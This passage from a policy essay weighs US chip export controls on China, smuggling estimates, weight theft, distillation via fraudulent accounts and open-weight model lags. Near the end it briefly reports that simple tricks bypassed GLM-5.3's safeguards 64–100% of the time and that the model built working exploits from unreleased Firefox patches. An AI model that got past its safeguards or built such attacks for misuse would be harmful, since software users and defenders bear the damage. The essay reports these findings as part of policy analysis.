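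| Few suppliers | Strong: five companies make most of the advanced equipment | Mixed: few labs have the best models, but many publish good ones | Weak: researchers in many countries can find the same method |
| Visible facilities | Mixed: factories are easy to see, but a box of chips is not | Weak: a stolen copy fits on a few drives | Weak: there may be nothing to see |
| Tacit skill | Strong for making chips, weak for using them | Weak: the training is already done | Mixed: a method may be simple to describe but hard to use at scale |
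| Agreement among suppliers | Mixed: the allies have cooperated, but Washington keeps changing its own rules | Weak: Chinese and American companies release open-weight models | Weak: no agreement covers published research |

Farrell's general claim is therefore too broad for chips, but it is about right for algorithms and for weights that have left a lab. Someone who steals a fighter design still faces a long manufacturing project, but stolen weights are already the finished product, so the Gillis' argument mostly doesn't apply to them.

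Controlling chips also gives some protection to model weights and algorithms. A rival that steals weights or learns an algorithm still needs computing power to use it, much as the Soviet Union needed milling machines to use what Walker's ring had given it. But better algorithms let older or fewer chips do the same work, whereas better information could not have made a bad milling machine capable of cutting a quiet propeller. McGuire worries that small open-weight models may one day be able to do very dangerous things on an ordinary personal computer. Controls on advanced chips would then not keep those abilities from anyone.

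## Whether chip export controls hold China back

Advanced AI chips depend on companies in several countries, and China cannot yet replace the most important of them. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI. AMD and Google design many of the others. None of the three owns a chip factory, so they rely mainly on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Samsung, in South Korea, is the closest alternative.

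TSMC prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. Shorter wavelengths can print smaller transistors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government has never let it sell one to China, so Chinese chipmakers have to use older machines that work at 193 nanometres. They can still make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes, but the extra passes are slow and ruin more chips.

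An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, does this with stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. China's CXMT is trying to catch up, but for now a shortage of HBM probably limits China's output of AI chips more than a shortage of processors does.

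### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, banned a chip only if it was very fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed down the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the ban to them a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million.

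In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The worldwide scheme followed in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, when exporters were due to start complying with most of it.

The administration blocked exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and relented in July. But China restricted imports of the chip, and sales did not resume, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes.

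Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales became a rule in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. Nvidia may send China at most half as many H200s as it sells to customers in the United States, and buyers must keep unauthorised users from renting the chips. The change has had little effect so far. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, which is under 2% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use.

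The Trump administration made its biggest move to tighten the controls on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence before a data centre anywhere in the world can use advanced American chips to supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. American companies don't need these licences if they report what they send. The rule also formally abolished the worldwide scheme of January 2025. The Bureau said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

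Officials set a low limit on how much computing power Chinese companies can rent without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. But the limit applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company may be able to rent a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected ones. Those chips would be useless for one big training run but quite good for running finished models.

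Congress may tighten the controls further. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects it to pass several measures by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks got the act into the Senate's annual defence bill in July. Another measure, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from selling China the best lithography machines it can still sell there.

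### How many chips smugglers bring in

Analysts add up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents. A chip that does half as much arithmetic per second as an H100 counts as half an H100.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, made an influential early estimate of the trade in banned chips. Its researchers found 132 listings for these chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). Sellers who gave figures had an average of about 1,200 chips in stock per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. To estimate the trade for all of 2024, the researchers multiplied a plausible number of sellers by a plausible number of chips per seller and got 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

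Epoch AI later used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing, discounted the total because some allegations might be wrong, and scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it estimated grey-market sales in China, much as CNAS had. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second gave 700,000. Epoch combined them into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

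The detection rate is the shakiest number in this calculation. Partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch guessed that investigators and reporters had noticed about a quarter of the smuggling. A rate of 10% would imply eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of allegations. In one, prosecutors say people at the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out chips. Nvidia has since said it found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is true, the list shrinks to about 171,000, though Epoch had already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing.

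Customs records provide separate evidence of possible chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). A gap this large in server trade is suspicious, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

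In a newer estimate, the research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. This is above Epoch's median but within its range, and it probably includes most of another year's smuggling.

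The trade in restricted chips has become quite organised. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace them to Chinese universities and through transit countries. Grunewald describes financing documents showing that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor whose supplier was part of an online alcohol business. Moonshot disputes the documents.

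### Where China gets the rest of its compute

ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute that Chinese companies could use in early 2026:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
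| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst, working separately, also got 2.8 million by instead estimating how much computing China's AI companies would need to train and run their models. In a speech, a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit arithmetic, as they usually do, that is about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside the country.

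The largest source, renting chips abroad, was also legal. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent any chip from a data centre abroad, as long as the owner was not Chinese. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had access to a large cluster in Malaysia, and Alibaba and Tencent used others across Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data so far. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't matter, which seems right, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other but the engineers can be on another continent. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

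China gained a lot from the warnings and loopholes that let it buy hardware legally. Companies had a year to stock up on A800s and H800s and at most about 15 months to buy H20s. China also stockpiled chipmaking equipment, which probably matters more in the long run, because chips wear out or become obsolete, while a lithography machine can make new ones for years.

Huawei made most of the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count, about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B and 650,000 of its 910C. On paper, each 910C does about three-quarters as much arithmetic as an H100, but its real performance is less certain because few outsiders have tested it in large clusters. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Huawei's chips have many defects and are scattered among many developers, which makes large training runs harder. Not all of the chips are fully Chinese, because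 Huawei reportedly got many of its processors from TSMC through a front company. The November rule is meant to block that route.

### How far behind this leaves China

ChinaTalk's total for China is about 14% of the world's AI compute. Five American companies own more than 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice China's total. Even 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would only match what Elon Musk's xAI had at the end of 2025.

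The consultancy Rhodium Group puts the current gap between the two countries at about six to one. Its analysts estimate in *Recursive Self-Denial* that strictly enforcing controls on smuggled and rented chips and stopping H200 sales would widen the gap to twelve to one in 2027. ChinaTalk's figures support this estimate, since smuggled and rented chips make up about half of its total.

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a country with a sixth as much compute is about 23 months behind. Strict enforcement of export controls would add another nine months, a delay that matters most if AGI is near.

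China is two years behind in compute but only months behind in models. Compute is only one of several inputs, and a country can concentrate what it has on a few models. But Chinese developers say the shortage hurts them. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs could put huge amounts of compute into research on the next generation, while his team used most of its own just to serve customers. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. These complaints are fairly credible because the Chinese government would much rather hear that Chinese chips are good enough, although developers might exaggerate a shortage to excuse weak results.

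### What DeepSeek's models showed

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model nearly as good as the best American ones. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips for about two months, which would have cost $5.6 million at ordinary rental prices. A month later it released R1, a version that could reason through hard problems, and many people concluded that the export controls had failed.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because Nvidia had sold the H800 legally. It did as much arithmetic as an H100 and was slower only at exchanging data with other chips, a weakness that DeepSeek's engineers worked around with clever software. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but little evidence about the stricter 2023 rule, which had not yet had time to have much effect. The $5.6 million also covered only the final training run, not the earlier experiments, salaries or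 the price of the chips.

But DeepSeek did show that a talented team could get near the frontier with about 2,000 good chips, and China would still have that many after any plausible crackdown on smuggling. The controls can keep China behind only if reaching the frontier takes more chips than China can get, as McGuire expects. Better algorithms weaken the controls by reducing the compute needed to match any particular model. They also help whoever has more chips, though, and American labs could use DeepSeek's published methods on far larger clusters.

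In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed repeatedly, and went back to Nvidia's for training while still using Huawei's to run the model.

### Training a model and running it

Training requires thousands of chips to work on one problem at once, so it needs fast arithmetic and fast connections between chips. Running a finished model is easier to divide among chips. To write each word or part of a word, the chips read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

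This is why the H20 was a useful loophole. In arithmetic speed, the 1.5 million H20s that China bought are equal to only about 224,000 H100s. But an H20 can read 4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for an H100, so in memory speed they are equal to about 1.8 million H100s. The true figure for running models is somewhere in between, because serving many users at once or reading a long document takes more arithmetic. Still, the rules in force from late 2023 to April 2025 limited China's ability to train models much more than its ability to run them.

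That choice made sense if the aim was to stop China from building the best model, but it looks worse now. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, which mostly consists of running the model on huge numbers of problems. If AI takes over AI research, the number of artificial researchers a lab has will also depend on how many copies of its model it can run. A country with an equally good model and a sixth of the compute would have about a sixth as many.

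A shortage of computing power for running models also limits how much the rest of the economy and the armed forces can use AI. Lin's complaint suggests that Chinese companies already have to choose between serving customers and doing research. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond to the November rule by training models at home and running them abroad. This would fit a gap in the rule, which does not cover small, unconnected data centres.

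### Why it is hard to enforce the rules

Chip shipments are much harder to follow than the bank payments that American officials are used to watching. Most international dollar payments pass through a small number of banks that keep records, check names against sanctions lists and would be ruined if they lost access to the dollar. Shell companies can move chips, and they have little to lose if they are caught. A server full of chips can go from a factory in Taiwan to an assembler, a distributor and a data centre in Malaysia, then be relabelled and driven away.

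The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to monitor chip exports. In 2025 its budget was about $190 million for all the exports it controls, and it had a single officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork in much the same way to move chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

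Officials also lack basic data. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but neither it nor the Trump administration put the proposal into force.

The Megaspeed case shows how much the US government relies on the companies it is supposed to regulate. According to McGuire, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a partner in November 2023, three weeks after Washington banned chip sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world and four days after a change of ownership made Megaspeed Singaporean on paper. Megaspeed had no customers and almost no money at the time, but it went on to import at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

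In late 2025 American officials asked Nvidia to check where the chips were, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. It later said it had found nearly all the missing chips in other warehouses, but it hasn't said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after press leaks had turned the case into a scandal. When senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December, he could not or would not tell them how many chips had gone to China.

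Licensing has its own problems. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that Commerce approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared empty and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. McGuire also points out that the rules don't stop anyone from selling AI chips to a Chinese company inside the United States. One such company, an affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, was a main supplier to Megaspeed.

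McGuire sees these as enforcement failures that Washington can fix. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses one possible remedy, which is to verify where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. This could detect that a server had been moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but it would not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Malaysia. Someone would also have to investigate the chips that stopped replying.

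Even poorly enforced controls are a real handicap for China. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese lab that relies on them gets only half to two-thirds as much compute for its money. Nvidia also won't repair smuggled chips. But a country willing to pay double can still get a great many chips.

### What the controls cost America

The most obvious cost is lost sales. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell to 9% in the financial year that ended in January 2026, according to Mills, and by May the company was no longer counting on any sales of data centre chips there. SemiAnalysis says that cloud companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of business since the November rule. Defenders of the controls reply that Nvidia can sell nearly every advanced chip that TSMC can make for it, so most chips that don't go to China are sold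 to someone else. That has been a good answer while chips are scarce, but it would be much weaker if the recent fall in AI shares led companies to cut spending on data centres.

A more serious objection is that the controls help China's own chip industry. By Mills's figures, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41%. Huang and others who want looser rules argue that selling to China would keep it dependent on American chips. Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing decided to replace foreign chips long before 2022. Its refusal of the H20 supports them, because it shows that Beijing wants its own chips even when it is free to buy American ones.

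But the controls did shift Chinese demand toward Huawei. Alibaba and ByteDance preferred Nvidia's chips, and when they lost access to them, Huawei gained rich customers and a lot of practice. How much this speeds China up depends on what is holding it back. Huawei seems able to sell every chip it can make, so the main limits are high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and lithography machines, which more customers cannot provide. If so, Washington's worst mistake was restricting chips while letting China buy so much of the equipment for making them.

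Rhodium's scenarios show how much depends on this. They give the following ratios of American to Chinese compute in 2030:

| American policy | China's chip industry struggles | China's chip industry succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: Chinese companies may rent chips from big American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict: strong enforcement, no H200 sales | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If compute kept doubling every nine months, strict controls would add about 16 months to the US lead if China's industry struggled, but about seven if it succeeded. Rhodium also points out that even the loose policy requires Washington to stop smuggling first, because China won't depend on chips rented from American companies if it can get the same ones elsewhere.

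The last drawback is retaliation. Farrell and Newman argue in *The Weaponized World Economy* that China studied how America used its chokepoints and built the means to do the same. Its strongest leverage comes from rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and much else, because it refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some car factories abroad had to stop work. During the negotiations that followed, Washington lifted new restrictions on chip design software, and soon afterwards it allowed H20 sales to China again.

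China went further that October. It claimed authority over foreign goods that contained even small amounts of its rare earths, much as Washington claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year truce. China suspended its new rules, and America suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. China's threat had directly weakened America's export controls. Rhodium thinks fear of more retaliation is one reason Washington may never fully commit to strict controls.

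Defenders of the chip controls can fairly reply that the squeeze of April 2025 was about tariffs, so giving up the controls would not have prevented it. China had also retaliated directly against chip rules, but on a smaller scale. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced its restrictions on HBM, Beijing banned exports to America of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. Defenders would rather mine and refine these metals elsewhere than give up the controls, because they think a government that gives way to one threat can expect another. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep much of this leverage during the years when advocates of racing most want the controls to hold.

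## Whether AI models and methods can be kept from rivals

One possible reason China's best models are only months behind, despite the country's shortage of compute, is that much of what American labs learn reaches their Chinese competitors. Competitors can obtain a company's algorithms, training methods or finished weights without the company noticing.

### Algorithms and the people who remember them

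AI labs used to publish most of their methods. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. The leading developers' ideas now spread mainly when researchers change jobs or other labs work them out independently.

Rivals can work out methods quickly, because knowing that something is possible saves a lot of searching. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite having limited information. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less compute.

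Even if a lab understood a rival's new method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The lab would also have to find out what works on its own systems. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy what other labs had learned. Some algorithms also save more compute in bigger training runs, so they give the most help to labs that already have the most chips.

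A researcher who changes jobs can bring knowledge that nobody has written down, including which experiments failed. Aschenbrenner's hour-long call might be enough to pass on a few central ideas, but building a frontier model takes a large team, and one person is unlikely to know how all of it works.

The security company Recorded Future (2025) considered it almost certain that China would keep using economic espionage and recruiting foreign talent. So far, American labs have an advantage because they pay more. By Epoch AI's figures, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. A lab can limit leaks by telling fewer people each secret, but this makes it harder for its researchers to help each other. For the government, the cheapest protection is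 probably to let foreign researchers stay, since those it drives out will take what they know with them.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are large files, but a thief could still copy them over a network. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes. Sending that much data takes about six hours at one gigabit per second. If a lab limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the transfer would take 26 days, giving the lab much longer to notice the theft.

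RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people use the weights, and preparing for dishonest employees as well as outside hackers. RAND thought that no lab could yet reach the highest level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. These measures inconvenience researchers who need to work with the weights every day, so a lab in a hurry will be tempted to put them off.

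Someone who stole a model would still need chips to run it and would not know how to build its successor. American labs release better models every few months, so a stolen one would soon be out of date. Theft would matter much more if AI could do most AI research, because the thief could then use the stolen model to develop the next one.

### Distillation

Distillation requires only ordinary access to a model, because the copier works from the model's answers to large numbers of questions. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic prohibits outsiders from distilling Claude and restricts access from China, so a Chinese lab that wants to distill it has to hide its identity.

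Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce, so each account may have looked fairly normal. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), American agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, and Anthropic has named seven labs. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then accused Moonshot of widespread distillation.

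China's Commerce Ministry called the American agencies' allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't excuse using fake accounts.

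It is much less clear how much of China's progress distillation explains. Epoch AI's essay tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill such as school mathematics. Distillation doesn't require an enormous amount of data. About four billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

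Distilling a model into a much smaller one loses much of its ability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on familiar benchmarks but worse on other tasks. To reason well in many settings, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, so the copier still needs to build the systems for that and pay for the compute.

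Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, adds in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he credits that model to Moonshot's good work on data, algorithms and much else, done with far fewer resources than its American rivals have. Anthropic puts more weight on distillation and export-control loopholes. It competes with the Chinese labs and wants stricter controls, so its account needs more outside evidence than it has.

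ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This limited evidence suggests that a well-informed developer thought distillation had some value, but not that it was essential.

To limit distillation, American labs can check customers' identities more carefully and look for accounts that behave alike. They can also reserve their best models for customers they trust, which would work better but lose them sales. A lab that sells a model to millions of people will probably never stop all distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) says that growing use of distillation could make the chip controls less effective, and Epoch AI's several-fold estimate suggests the effect could be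 large.

### Open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never take them back. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable releases included the full recipe for the training data, so people who download such a model can run and modify it but can't rebuild it from scratch.

American open-weight models currently give China very little. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the best closed models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, only about three months behind. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American releases would have barely slowed Moonshot, though it might have made American companies more dependent on Chinese models.

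Giving away an expensive model can make commercial sense. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that publishing Kimi K3's weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computing infrastructure. That is especially useful to a company that can't get enough chips to serve everyone itself. A Chinese lab might stop publishing its weights if it had plenty of chips or a model good enough to charge a lot for. In April, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving away from publishing its weights.

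### How far behind the followers are

Raschka's figure comes from the Progress Index, in which the testing company Artificial Analysis combines benchmark scores. He takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before Raschka made his calculation on 3 December.

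The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. If nobody releases a better open-weight model for another three months, the gap will be about six months.

Epoch AI calculated the longer lag in cybersecurity in a similar way, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's capabilities index, with a score of 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 roughly matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

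Other studies have measured the lag with different tests. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch's general index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private benchmarks.

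| Source | What it compares with the best closed or American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models, general ability, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
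| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The estimates show no clear trend. AISI's figure fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025, but Edwards and Emberson's was slightly higher than Epoch's estimate of three months the previous October.

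The real gap is probably larger than most of these numbers. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Developers can also train for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and the longer lag on private ones suggests this makes open-weight models look better than they are. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the best closed models did fairly well on the well-defined ones, such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those. Lambert has warned in Interconnects that an average can hide a very different result on one of the tests.

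Past lags also don't show how fast the leaders are moving now. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score. Even if two countries had equally good models, the one with more chips could run many more copies. On the other hand, Chinese labs may have better unreleased models too, which would make China's true lag shorter.

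### Cheaper training helps leaders as well as followers

Pilz and colleagues explain why a lead can last even though everything leaks. They write a model's performance as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money a developer spends on compute for training. The function *f*ₕ converts money into computation at current hardware prices, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance with current algorithms. As chips and algorithms improve, a follower needs less money to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the leader's budget also buys more than before, which they call the performance effect. The leader therefore reaches new abilities first, even as the old ones spread.

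Training a program to classify 93% of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. If frontier models followed the same trend, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach each level of performance about 21 months after the leader, for as long as the ratio of their budgets stayed the same. If distillation let it reach the same level with a third of the compute, the delay would fall to about 11 months.

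These numbers are only illustrative, but the measured lags are mostly shorter than either. Chinese labs may be unusually efficient, concentrate their compute on a few models, or copy more than distillation alone would give them. Epoch AI still doubts that the labs can fully make up for having a tenth of the compute. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said the gap may be widening.

Followers catch up completely when a task has a ceiling on performance. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better one is now worth almost nothing. But in direct competition, such as high-speed trading, a small advantage can be worth a great deal. War is usually more like trading than reading digits, although it may have ceilings too. For example, if an AI had already found every serious flaw in a computer system, a better AI couldn't find any more.

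### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), separates two aims that people often confuse. One is to control the most advanced AI of the day. The other is to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, from people who would misuse it. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the first aim is fairly realistic because frontier models need enormous data centres. The second gets harder every year as the ability becomes cheaper to reproduce, because governments would have to monitor more and more people.

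She would therefore treat the time between an ability's first appearance and its spread as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build capacity to make vaccines. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread a little, or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, partly because limiting what people develop becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

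This has since been tried in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its hacking-capable model, Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities. That was slightly sooner than the six to 18 months Anthropic had estimated, although GLM-5.3 still scores below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

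Five months was enough time to find many flaws but not to fix them everywhere. Epoch AI later had GLM-5.3 study Firefox patches that had not yet reached users, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The model worked out what the patches fixed and built working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a patch may therefore show attackers where the flaw is, so defenders have to get the patch to users quickly.

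In October, companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Lambert reconsidered his support for open models, though he thought the strain on emergency responders seemed to be a sign that the system was working. It is too early to say whether the head start prevented much harm.

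### Abilities too dangerous to let spread

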